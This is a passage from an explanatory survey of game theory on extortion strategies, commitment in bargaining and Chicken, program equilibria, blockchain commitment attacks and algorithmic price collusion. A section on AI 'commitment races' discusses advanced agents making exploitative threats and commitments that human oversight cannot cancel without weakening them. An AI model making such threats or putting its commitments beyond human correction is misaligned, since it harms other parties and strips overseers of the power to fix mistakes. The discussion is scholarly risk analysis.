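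Because the hosts evolve slowly, their strategy stays nearly fixed, as Row's does while Row is at lunch. A host surrounded by cooperative symbionts would do even better by defecting, but if hosts evolved quickly, defection would soon spread and the symbionts would stop cooperating. Biologists call the advantage of evolving slowly the Red King effect.

### What people do when a program extorts them

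In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play against one of four computer programs. The programs used extortion or generosity with a factor of 3 ("strong") or 1.5 ("mild"). The students weren't told what kind of opponent they had or how many rounds they would play. They played 60 rounds, each paying 50, 30, 10 or 0 euro cents (the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 multiplied by ten).

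| Program | Its payoff per round if the student always cooperated | Its actual payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 37.3 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 33.1 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 30 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 30 cents | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs beat their opponents, as the theory requires, and the generous programs lost to theirs, but the generous programs earned more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate programs and 68% against generous ones. Against generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against extortionate programs, it rose from 30% to 40%, a change that could easily be due to chance. A third of the students facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity.

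Extortion also lowered the total payoff. Excluding the €10 participation fee, students earned about 13 cents a round against strong extortion and 28 against strong generosity. Adding the program's payoff brings the totals to about 32 and 52 cents, compared with 20 for mutual defection and 60 for full cooperation. In theory, extortion lowers the total by less than 4 cents if the victim cooperates fully, so nearly all of the loss came from the students' refusal to cooperate.

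Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9. The researchers consider this refusal to cooperate a form of costly punishment, and more than half the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Slow learning alone is a weaker explanation, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. Always cooperating would have earned a student about 9 cents a round more than always defecting against strong extortion, and 8 cents more against strong generosity.

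The programs' opening moves may explain part of the gap, though. The generous programs began by cooperating, while the extortionate ones began by defecting and never cooperated after a round of mutual defection. Students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. A student who copied the program's last move would have cooperated throughout against a generous program and eventually ended up in permanent mutual defection with an extortionate one, without any wish to punish it. An extortioner has to defect first in a game of limited length, because otherwise an opponent who always defected would finish ahead of it.

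### When extortion pays

People extort each other more successfully when one side has more power. In one treatment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could replace a partner. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power behaved as extortioners.

| | Privileged player extorted | Privileged player didn't extort |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged player's cooperation | 37.1% | 51.9% |
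| Partners' cooperation | 59.2% | 51.9% |
| Privileged player's payoff | 27.1 cents | 22.1 cents |
| Partner's payoff | 16.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

Here the victims kept cooperating, and extortion mostly moved money from one player to the other. The extortioner gained 5 cents and the partner lost 6, so their combined payoff was only about 2% lower. But the players chose whether to extort, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

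In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that participants tried to get more than their partners but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion only made cooperation break down.

An outside reward can also make extortion worthwhile. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes games of 49 rounds in which some players could earn a €10 bonus for outdoing their partner. Players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did in groups without a bonus, and earned more only when the bonus was added. Their partners often defected in protest, but the extortioners were no more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in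 the first 30.

The reward can come from the extortioner's own side. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, subgroups elected representatives to play a game in which everyone faced a risk unless their joint contributions reached a target. Voters favoured representatives who contributed less on their own subgroup's behalf and got the other subgroups to make up the difference.

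### How long does the game have to last?

The original theory assumes the game never ends. Dimou and McAvoy worked out which relations between expected payoffs Row can force when the game continues after each round with a fixed probability. With the usual payoffs, the lowest continuation probability that allows a factor of χ is 1 − 2(χ − 1)/(4χ + 1) for both extortion and generosity.

| Factor | Lowest chance of another round | Average length of such a game |
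|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal payoffs) | 1 | endless |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 7 rounds |
| 3 | 0.69 | 3.25 rounds |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.3 rounds |

Equality is the hardest relation to force. Tit-for-tat guarantees equal payoffs in an endless game, but in a finite one Column can defect in what turns out to be the last round and finish 5 ahead because Row can't respond. A harsh extortioner can enforce its relation in a much shorter game. With an extortion factor of 3, even at the lowest workable chance of another round, Row averages 3.73 against a fully cooperative Column, who averages 1.91.

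Dimou and McAvoy also proved that more memory would not give Row more power. If any strategy, however complicated, can force a relation, then so can one that uses only Column's last move and the probabilities with which Row chose its own last move. A computer can quickly check whether Row can force a given relation and, if so, find a strategy that does.

Earlier proofs for endless games assumed that the long-run average payoffs converge. Column can prevent this by alternating blocks of cooperation and defection, each three times as long as the last. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) shows that Row's control still holds in such cases. Row's chance of cooperating can't change by more than 1 between the first round and any later one, which limits how far the running total can stray from the target. When Row holds Column's payoff at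 2 with the strategy given earlier, Column's expected total after 1,000 rounds is within 3 points of 2,000. By the same argument, Row's expected total surplus in the extortion example stays within 26 points of three times Column's, however long the game lasts.

Exact control can fail if players care about more than the payoffs in the table. In *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, Liu, Wang and Wu (2026) add a psychological penalty for acting against one's own values. They prove that no strategy can then force an exact linear relation. Under some conditions, Row can still force an inequality, for example by keeping Column's payoff below a chosen level.

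### What if Column can leave?

All these results assume that Column has to keep playing. *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control* (Kangas, 2026) lets either player end the relationship after any round and counts the payoffs each has collected by then. Suppose Row opens with a defection, as an extortioner must, and Column cooperates and then leaves. Row has 5, a surplus of 4, and Column has 0, a surplus of −1. The three-to-one relation fails because the later rounds that would have restored it never take place. Column could also stay until a round favors it and leave before Row can respond.

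Kangas proves that Row can force a relation against every such opponent only if it holds on average in each round by itself, since Column may make any round the last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, this means that Row must cooperate with the same probability p in every round and ignore what Column does. The relation that remains is

(1 + p) × Row's total + (4 − p) × Column's total = 5(1 + 3p − p²) × the expected number of rounds.

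For example, if Row tosses a coin each round, then on average 1.5 times Row's total payoff plus 3.5 times Column's equals 11.25 times the number of rounds. Row can no longer force a relation between only the two payoffs, because the equation always includes the number of rounds, which Column can decide. In some other two-player games, a player can still force such a relation.

The theorem covers every possible opponent, including those who would leave for no good reason. No payoff in the table is negative, so a Column that cares only about its own total would leave only if it could do better elsewhere. If it can't, Row may still be able to extort it. In the experiment on asymmetric power, the extortioner could replace a partner, and most of the cooperation survived.

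## What happens when several players try to commit?

When two players can both try to commit first, both can end up worse off than if neither had that power. The standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. If only one driver can commit, that driver commits to going straight and gets 4, while the other swerves and gets 1.

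Without commitment, Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver goes straight half the time. Swerving then gives 3 or 1 with equal chances, and going straight gives 4 or 0, so both moves average 2. This mixed equilibrium is a natural baseline when nothing indicates which driver should swerve.

### When commitments can fail

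Suppose both drivers decide at the same time whether to try to commit to going straight, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one attempt succeeds, the other driver sees this and swerves. If both succeed, the drivers crash. If neither succeeds, they play the mixed equilibrium.

If the opponent doesn't try to commit, a driver gets 2 + 2q on average by trying and 2 by not trying. If the opponent does try, a driver gets 2 + q − 3q² on average by trying and 2 − q by not trying, since not trying yields 1 with probability q and 2 otherwise. Trying is therefore better whatever the other driver does, as long as q is below 2/3.

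When both try, however, their total payoff is 4 + 2q − 6q², which falls below 4 once q exceeds 1/3. When q is between 1/3 and 2/3, the power to commit therefore harms both drivers.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Neither tries | Only one tries (that driver, the other) | Both try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 2, 2 | 2.33, 1.83 | 2.08, 2.08 |
| 1/3 | 2, 2 | 2.67, 1.67 | 2, 2 |
| 1/2 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 | 1.75, 1.75 |
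| 0.6 | 2, 2 | 3.2, 1.4 | 1.52, 1.52 |

In the last two rows, deciding whether to try to commit is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument that a leader can't lose from being able to commit doesn't apply here, because even if one driver declines to try, the other still can.

Above 2/3, a driver who expects the other to try to commit does better by not trying. The drivers then face a new game of Chicken over who tries to commit. If they both randomise, each averages only 1.33.

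The loss also depends on what the drivers do when no attempt succeeds. Suppose they follow a custom that gives one of them the right of way. The favoured driver then has nothing to gain from trying to commit, so only the other driver tries, and the total stays at 5.

### Demands in bargaining

Bargainers face a similar choice in deciding how firmly to stand by a demand. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1956 that a negotiator can gain from being unable to back down. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) recounts one of his examples, a government that stirs up public opinion until it can't make concessions.

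In 1982, Vincent Crawford turned this idea into a formal model in which two bargainers make demands at the same time and may later be able to back down. According to Miettinen and Vanberg, Crawford found that when commitments are unlikely to hold, both bargainers make aggressive, incompatible demands in the only equilibrium. A bargainer loses little if an aggressive demand fails to hold, and gains a lot if it holds while the other bargainer's fails. Dutta (2011) restates the result in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, where every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement if backing down is unlikely to bring a large loss.

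Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in 2008 that a small cost of making commitments can make deadlock much more likely, because the cost discourages moderate commitments first. If two bargainers would split the money equally anyway, neither will pay to commit to half. But if one stays uncommitted, the other has a reason to pay to commit to much more than half.

Players can still avoid waste when backing down carries a penalty. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) studies bargainers who know in advance the penalty each would face for backing down, which grows with the size of the concession. In every equilibrium without randomising, their demands add up to exactly what is available. If one player demands too much, the other is left with so little that they would rather have no deal than back down, so the first player has to give in.

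For example, if each player loses 1 for every unit it concedes, either player's share can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. If the first player instead loses 2 per unit, that player gets between 1/2 and 3/4. Losing more by conceding therefore helps the first player, but the total doesn't change. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta finds that bargainers who know each other well agree immediately, although the model also has equilibria with delay.

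### Why larger groups get stuck

Miettinen and Vanberg studied three or more players who divide a fixed sum. At the start of each round, each player can declare the smallest share it will accept. Each declaration binds the player for that round with a fixed probability and otherwise lapses. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division. If too few players accept, they try again in the next round, when the money is worth less to them. Without commitments, they would agree in the first round.

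If a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium in which the players demand so much that they can agree only when at most one commitment holds. No player can gain by demanding less, because to make a deal possible when someone else's commitment also holds, a player would have to accept no more than it could expect from waiting.

The table shows the results of this equilibrium for three players with a discount factor of 0.9. The sum they divide is 1.

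| Chance that a commitment holds | Chance of agreement in each round | Average number of rounds | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78% | 1.3 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 35% | 2.8 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 9.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 36 | 0.22 |

Each player expects a third of the total, so everyone is worse off than the 1/3 they would average if nobody could commit.

The players could avoid this loss by each demanding only a third. But this is an equilibrium only if commitments hold at least 63% of the time. Below that, a player gains by demanding slightly more, because someone else's commitment may fail and leave money to spare. The extra demand blocks agreement if everyone's commitment holds, but that is too unlikely to deter the player. Some loss is therefore unavoidable in the first two rows, while in the last two the players lose because they fail to coordinate on the better equilibrium.

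The required probability rises with the size of the group. By Miettinen and Vanberg's formula, it is 92% for ten players and 97% for 27, the number of countries in the European Union.

Letting a proposal pass with one vote against it eliminates the delay. The proposer can then leave out whoever demands the most, so players undercut one another until nobody makes an aggressive demand. This maximizes the group's total but doesn't protect each member. With three players and majority rule, the proposer takes 0.7, gives 0.3 to one of the others and leaves the third with nothing. Miettinen and Vanberg note that their model omits the harm a majority can do to people who voted against its decision.

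### Giving up options

Players can also harm themselves by giving up good moves before a game begins. Dutta's 2012 thesis contains this example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8, 8 | 10, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **B** | 0, 10 | 6, 6 | 3, 5 |
| **C** | 2, 4 | 5, 3 | −1, −1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both to play A, which gives each of them 8. Suppose each player can first give up some moves for good, at a tiny loss of payoff. If both give up A, they play B and get 6 each. If only Column gives up A, Row will want to play A. Column will expect this and play C, which gives Row 4, so Row can't gain by keeping A. The power to commit has therefore created an equilibrium that is worse for both, though they can still keep all their moves and get 8 each.

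In other games, the same power can guarantee the best outcome. Suppose both players rank the outcomes the same way but might settle on a poor one because each expects the other to. Dutta proves that they will reach the best outcome if committing slightly lowers a player's payoff and each player can bind itself to make no further commitments. A player who expected a poor outcome would accept that loss and commit to the good move. So if a player makes no commitment, the other can infer that it expects the good outcome and play accordingly.

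This argument fails in some games if players cannot promise not to commit. A player might commit to a mediocre outcome because it expects a worse one otherwise.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study "absolute commitments", which can't be revoked and can depend on what other players have committed to. Their example is the secret letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate could deter an enemy who knows about it. But suppose the enemy has spies who will read the letter, and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. Then an order to retaliate would cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

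Private individuals can make somewhat similar commitments with smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. Once a smart contract is running, its creator no longer controls it. Anyone can read it, so in principle one contract can check which contract another player has chosen. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models each contract as a set of moves that a player gives up at different points in a game. A player can also choose an empty contract, which gives up no moves, so being able to commit first is never a disadvantage in this model.

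In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, one player owns a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The other player, the controller, then decides whether to trigger nuclear annihilation, which is infinitely bad for both. Without commitment, the threat of annihilation isn't credible, so the owner keeps the coin and gets 1, while the controller gets 0. If the controller can commit to annihilation unless it receives the coin, the owner hands it over, and the controller gets 1 and the owner 0. The threat moves the coin from one player to the other but leaves the total payoff at 1.

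To find every outcome that the first player to commit can bring about in a two-player game, one can work backward from the end:

1. At each end point, list the outcome there.
2. Where the second player chooses between two branches, keep an outcome only if the other branch's list contains something the second player likes less. The first player can use that as a threat.
3. Where the first player chooses, combine the lists from both branches. If the second player can also make commitments, add any other outcome further down that it would prefer to something on the combined list.

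The first player then chooses its favourite outcome from the list at the start of the game. In the coin game, the controller can bring about peace (0, 1) or annihilation if the owner keeps the coin, and peace (1, 0) or annihilation if the owner hands it over. At the owner's move, both peaceful outcomes stay on the list because annihilation is worse for the owner than either. Annihilation comes off the list because no outcome is worse for the owner. The controller then picks (1, 0).

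*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that conditional commitments, unlike unconditional ones, also overcome the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Row can commit to cooperate if Column commits to cooperate, and to defect otherwise. Column then gets 3 by agreeing and 1 by refusing, so Column does better to agree, and the players' combined payoff rises from 2 under mutual defection to 6.

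But Row can also use this power to demand more. It could commit to cooperate with a probability of just over 1/3 if Column commits to cooperate with certainty. Column would get slightly more than 1 and still do better by agreeing, while Row would get about 4.33. The harshest one-sided demand in a repeated game leads to the same result, but here the players meet only once and don't need to be patient.

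### Threats against threats

With three players, the result can depend on who commits first. In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, Ann first goes left or right. Cleo chooses next if Ann goes left, and Ben chooses next if she goes right.

| Path | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann left, Cleo left | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ann left, Cleo right | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ann right, Ben left | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ann right, Ben right | 4 | 2 | 1 |

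Without commitments, Ann goes right and Ben goes left, for a total payoff of 11. The outcome is the same if only one player can commit, whichever player that is. But suppose Ann can commit first and Ben second. Ann commits to going left unless Ben commits to going right. If Ben refuses, Cleo will choose right and Ben will get 1, so he agrees and gets 2. Compared with the outcome without commitments, Ann gains 1, Ben loses 2 and Cleo loses 3, so the total falls to 7.

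If Cleo can commit before Ann, she can prevent this by promising to go left if Ann makes the threat. Ben would then get 3 by refusing, and Ann would get 2 instead of 3, so Ann doesn't make the threat. If Cleo can commit only after the other two, her promise doesn't help, because Ben knows that once he has refused, Cleo would rather go right and get 3.

Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that if a game keeps its original outcome when a certain number of players can make absolute commitments, it also keeps that outcome when fewer can. Checking whether a game keeps its outcome is easy for two-player games in which the players can see each other's moves, but in general it is computationally very hard, so a designer may be unable in practice to confirm that a complicated system is safe.

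### Who pays for the commitments?

Landis and Schwartzbach examined two published designs for an escrow, which holds a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Both designs work as intended if nobody can make absolute commitments, but only one still works if the parties can. In the other, a seller who commits first can make an honest buyer lose a deposit. The seller doesn't get the deposit, so this matters only if the seller is willing to hurt the buyer without gaining anything.

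In another case, commitments help everyone except the person being paid. Blockchain users bid for limited space in the next batch of transactions, and the miner who assembles the batch collects their fees. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers three bidders and two slots. Suppose the bidders value a slot at 6, 8 and 10. In an ordinary auction, the two highest bidders each pay about 6, just enough to outbid the third.

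Suppose the highest bidder can make an absolute commitment. It commits to bid almost nothing if the other two bid even less and leave the second slot to chance, and to bid as usual otherwise.

| | Bidder who values a slot at 6 | At 8 | At 10 | Miner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| With the commitment | 3 | 4 | 10 | about 0 | 17 |

All three bidders gain, and the miner loses nearly all its revenue. The combined payoff of the bidders and the miner falls slightly, because the second slot sometimes goes to the bidder who values it least. The middle bidder accepts because a 50% chance of a free slot is worth 4, while winning the ordinary auction is worth 2. It would refuse if it valued a slot more than twice as much as the lowest bidder does.

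Landis and Schwartzbach found that such a scheme can also work in large auctions if bidders' values are close enough together. For example, if values are spread evenly over a range, it almost always works as long as bidders outnumber slots by less than about 53%. They warn that widespread use could make these auctions unviable, so bidders who gain today could later lose the service.

First movers can also use commitments to harm buyers. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) show how the first of several competing sellers to commit could in theory charge a monopoly price by making the others commit to even higher prices. They don't think anyone could do this on current blockchains.

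### Programs that read one another

In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can also cooperate without either committing first. Each submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by replacing their own.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the simplest example, a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one player submits it, it defects and the other player gets at most 1.

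Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games. Programs can support any outcome that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least their minmax payoff. Unlike the folk theorem for repeated games, this result doesn't require patient players or a second round, but it leaves the same problem of choosing among many equilibria.

Cooperation that depends on identical code is fragile. If two people write the program independently and one adds an extra space, both programs defect. Other researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. These programs can cooperate even when their code differs, but proving what a large neural network will do may be impossible in practice.

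Caspar Oesterheld proposed running the other program instead. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. If both players use this program, each simulation may start another until one cooperates immediately, which takes an average of 100 runs. Each earlier program then copies that move, so both players cooperate. A player who submits a program that always defects gets an average payoff of only 1.04 against it.

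This method has two problems when there are more than two players. If each program simulates two others, which each simulate two more, the number of simulations can grow without end. A program may also be unable to determine whom to punish. If Ben defects, he may only be punishing Cleo for an earlier defection in his own simulation.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) solved both problems by having the programs simulate a repeated game. Each program draws a random round number. If it draws round 1, it acts immediately. If it draws a later round, it simulates all the programs in every earlier round and responds to the full history. It controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, so each of them behaves as if it were in that earlier round. Every simulation is of an earlier round, so the process ends. The programs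 store results to avoid repeating simulations.

If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than its minmax payoff. Without a shared source, programs that work by simulation cannot support every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difference with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who tries to run off with more can get 14, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. The other two can therefore deter a cheat only by hiring lawyers at the same time.

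With shared random numbers, both punishers see the same simulated behaviour and act together. Without them, a pirate can cheat three-quarters of the time so that the others' simulations give different results. Each of the other two sees cheating in only three-quarters of its own simulations, so both see it 56% of the time. The cheating pirate averages at least 10.66 whatever punishment the others choose, so the pirates can't sustain an agreement to share equally.

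Even without shared random numbers, the new programs can support more outcomes than Oesterheld's original ones. They can still support full cooperation if each player's payoff is the sum of separate effects from each player's move. Payoffs in the pirate game don't have this form, because a second lawyer changes what the first one achieves. Cooper and colleagues left open exactly which outcomes simulation can support in general.

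### Would advanced AI systems race to commit?

Some researchers worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems would rush to commit before others do. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. In Chicken, such an agent will swerve if it learns that the other driver has already committed to going straight, even if the other driver did so just to exploit it. Each agent therefore wants to commit as soon as possible.

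An agent that commits early has had less time to think and knows less about the others. Two agents might make incompatible commitments before either learns of the other's. Kokotajlo warned that the results could be disastrous, though he called his claims vaguely stated and weakly held. The danger is greatest when agents commit at nearly the same time or can't see each other's commitments. If one clearly commits first and the other sees it in time, the second agent gets a bad deal, but both avoid disaster.

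*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent system could avoid being manipulated by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. An April 2025 addition said that this argument had a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposed method might stop a small conflict between commitments from turning into a disaster.

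An agent could also adopt a policy of never giving in to commitments made to exploit it. If other drivers know it will go straight against anyone who commits to going straight, they have no reason to commit. But this policy works only if others know about it before they commit, so agents might race to adopt it. Two agents with different ideas of what counts as exploitation could still crash.

A compulsory delay before commitments take effect would give agents time to notice a conflict and withdraw. They would also need rules for who withdraws, or they could play Chicken over that decision. Commitments that take effect only when everyone agrees, as legal contracts do, avoid this problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that a set of conditional commitments can serve the same purpose.

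Similar problems could arise with AI assistants that negotiate for people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a possible arms race in which assistants that can commit more credibly get better results for their users, potentially at other people's expense. The same ability could let assistants make promises that others can check.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents able to make credible promises may also be able to make credible threats. Commitments by a few agents could set off others across a network and do far more damage than anyone intended. Human oversight can't easily remove this risk without weakening the commitments. If a person can cancel an AI system's commitment, others have less reason to believe it, so people who want to be believed have an incentive to give up the power to correct a mistake.

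## Do pricing and learning algorithms steer one another?

A seller that lets an algorithm set its prices commits to a fixed rule for turning past events into the next price, at least until it replaces the algorithm. A rival can try different prices, see how the algorithm reacts, and settle on whatever earns the most against it. Unlike the programs in the previous section, the rival doesn't need to read any code.

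Simple learning programs can end up charging high prices in this way. As Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. Two such programs set prices in a simulated market, where each could see what both had charged in the previous round and learned from its own profits. They came to charge more than the competitive price, which is the price in the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Although neither was programmed to punish price cuts, if one cut its price, the other did too, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

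Something similar may happen in real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Q-learning is unlikely to be the cause, however. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that such algorithms need long and costly training, and that competitors can easily exploit them.

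*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) challenges the view, held by many economists, that punishment is the defining feature of collusion. These economists reason that if prices are high and no seller is threatening another, some seller must be failing to maximise its profit.

### High prices without threats

In their simplest model, two sellers with no production costs compete in every round for a buyer who will pay up to 1. The cheaper seller makes the sale, and the sellers split it if their prices are equal. A monopolist would charge 1, but each seller here wants to undercut the other, so in a single round every Nash equilibrium has prices of at most two price steps (2 cents if 1 is a dollar and prices are in whole cents).

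The first seller deploys a no-regret algorithm, a learning rule that in the long run does about as well as the best single fixed price would have done. Suppose the second seller responds by drawing a new price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 each round. If the first seller charges x, it makes the sale with probability 1 − x and earns x(1 − x) on average, which is highest when x is 1/2. The algorithm therefore learns to charge about 1/2 and earns 1/4 per round. The second seller makes the sale whenever its own price is below 1/2, which happens half the time at an average price of 1/4, so it earns 1/8 per round. The buyer pays 3/8 on average instead of almost nothing.

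The second seller can do better by choosing its probabilities carefully. With very fine price steps, its best fixed distribution charges the full price of 1 about 37% of the time (exactly 1/e). It spreads the remaining probability over lower prices so that the first seller's chance of making a sale at any price x from 0.37 up is 0.37/x. Each of these prices then earns it 0.37 on average, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just under 1 the first seller's best choice.

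The algorithm therefore learns to charge almost 1 and makes the sale only when the second seller charges 1. The second seller makes the sale in the other 63% of rounds, at an average price of 0.58. Each seller earns 0.37, and the buyer pays 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same pattern in computer calculations with up to 200 price steps.

Neither seller threatens the other. The second seller can't, because its prices never depend on what the first seller does. It also doesn't need an especially sophisticated strategy to keep prices high. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if it earns at least as much as it would from uniformly random prices, the average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however small the price steps are.

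The first seller always shares in the gains. To earn an average of c per round, the second seller must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The first seller could have earned at least c²/8 by charging c/2 in every round, so a no-regret algorithm will earn about that much or more.

Although the first seller commits first, the second seller ends up as the leader in the sense used earlier. The second seller fixes a distribution of prices, and the first seller's algorithm gradually finds the best reply. Committing to a learning rule lets the other player influence what the rule learns. In this case, the first seller still earns as much as the second.

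The arrangement can even be an approximate Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms. This requires the first seller to use a stricter learning rule, called "no-swap-regret", which does about as well as it would have done by replacing any one of its prices with another every time that price came up. When the second seller uses its best fixed distribution against such a rule, neither seller can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other algorithm.

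### Which algorithms bring prices back down?

Prices return to the competitive level if both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms. The same happens if both use "mean-based" no-regret algorithms, which nearly always pick a price that would have earned close to the most on average so far. Many standard learning algorithms are mean-based. They compete because the highest price that either seller still charges would have earned less than some lower price, so both algorithms drop it. The same then happens to the next highest price, and so on down to the competitive level.

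Some pairs of no-regret algorithms can keep prices high indefinitely. Prices do eventually fall with mean-based algorithms, but the proof only guarantees this after an astronomically long time.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard algorithms against one another in every combination for 10 million periods. One algorithm, UCB, favours prices it hasn't tried much. Prices ended at competitive levels in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB and in five of the seven with it. When UCB played against itself, prices stayed near the maximum.

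Pairs of algorithms that used the rival's price to work out what each of their own alternative prices would have earned were pricing competitively within 10,000 periods. Pairs that learned only from their own results took a median of 600,000 periods, which is more than a year if sellers change prices once a minute.

### Who pays for the higher prices?

Both sellers earn more than under competitive pricing, and the buyer loses exactly their combined gain. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, the buyer always makes the purchase, so the price only determines how much the buyer pays. The payoffs of the sellers and the buyer add up to 1 whether the price is 0.02 or 0.74.

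When demand responds to price, higher prices lead some buyers not to buy, and the surplus from those sales is lost to both buyers and sellers. In the duopoly from the section on leadership, total surplus is 1/2 at a price of zero and 3/8 at the monopoly price, so the monopoly price eliminates a quarter of it.

### Exploiting a learner in other games

Pricing is one case of a general result. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a player facing any no-regret learner can get an average payoff as close as it likes to what a leader would get from the best mixed commitment. This player, the optimiser, plays the leader's strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best, and waits for the learner to find that reply.

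Steering a learning algorithm can lower the total payoff. In the two-by-two game from the section on leadership, with K = 4, an optimiser playing Row would gain by teaching Column to play Right, but the total would drop from 5 to 3. Column would still have no regret in the technical sense, because no fixed move would have done better against the moves Row made.

Deng and colleagues also show when the optimiser can't beat the leader's payoff. This is so if one player's gain is always the other's loss, if the learner has only two moves, or if it uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. A mean-based learner with three moves is more vulnerable. This is their example, with a small payoff filled in and the optimiser choosing the row:

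| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A leader can't average more than 0 here. It gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle.

Now suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, the learner finds that Left gives it the highest payoff and plays it. By round 500, Left's total is 5 points ahead of Right's, which is always 0. About five rounds of Bottom erase this lead, and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 point per round, but it would have lost 500 points in the first half, so its total only catches up with Right's at the very end. The optimiser therefore gets 2 in nearly every round of the second half, for an overall average of about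 1.

The learner averages about 0, the same as it would against a leader, so the total rises from 0 to about 1. It misses a better payoff because it weights old and new rounds equally. A no-swap-regret learner would not make this mistake for long, since replacing Right with Middle would have earned it an extra point in almost half the rounds.

An optimiser has less power over several learners at once than over one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimiser gets less than a leader would. With several learners, the optimiser can count only on the payoff it would get as a leader if the learners then coordinated through a mediator.

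### Training an agent to shape its opponent

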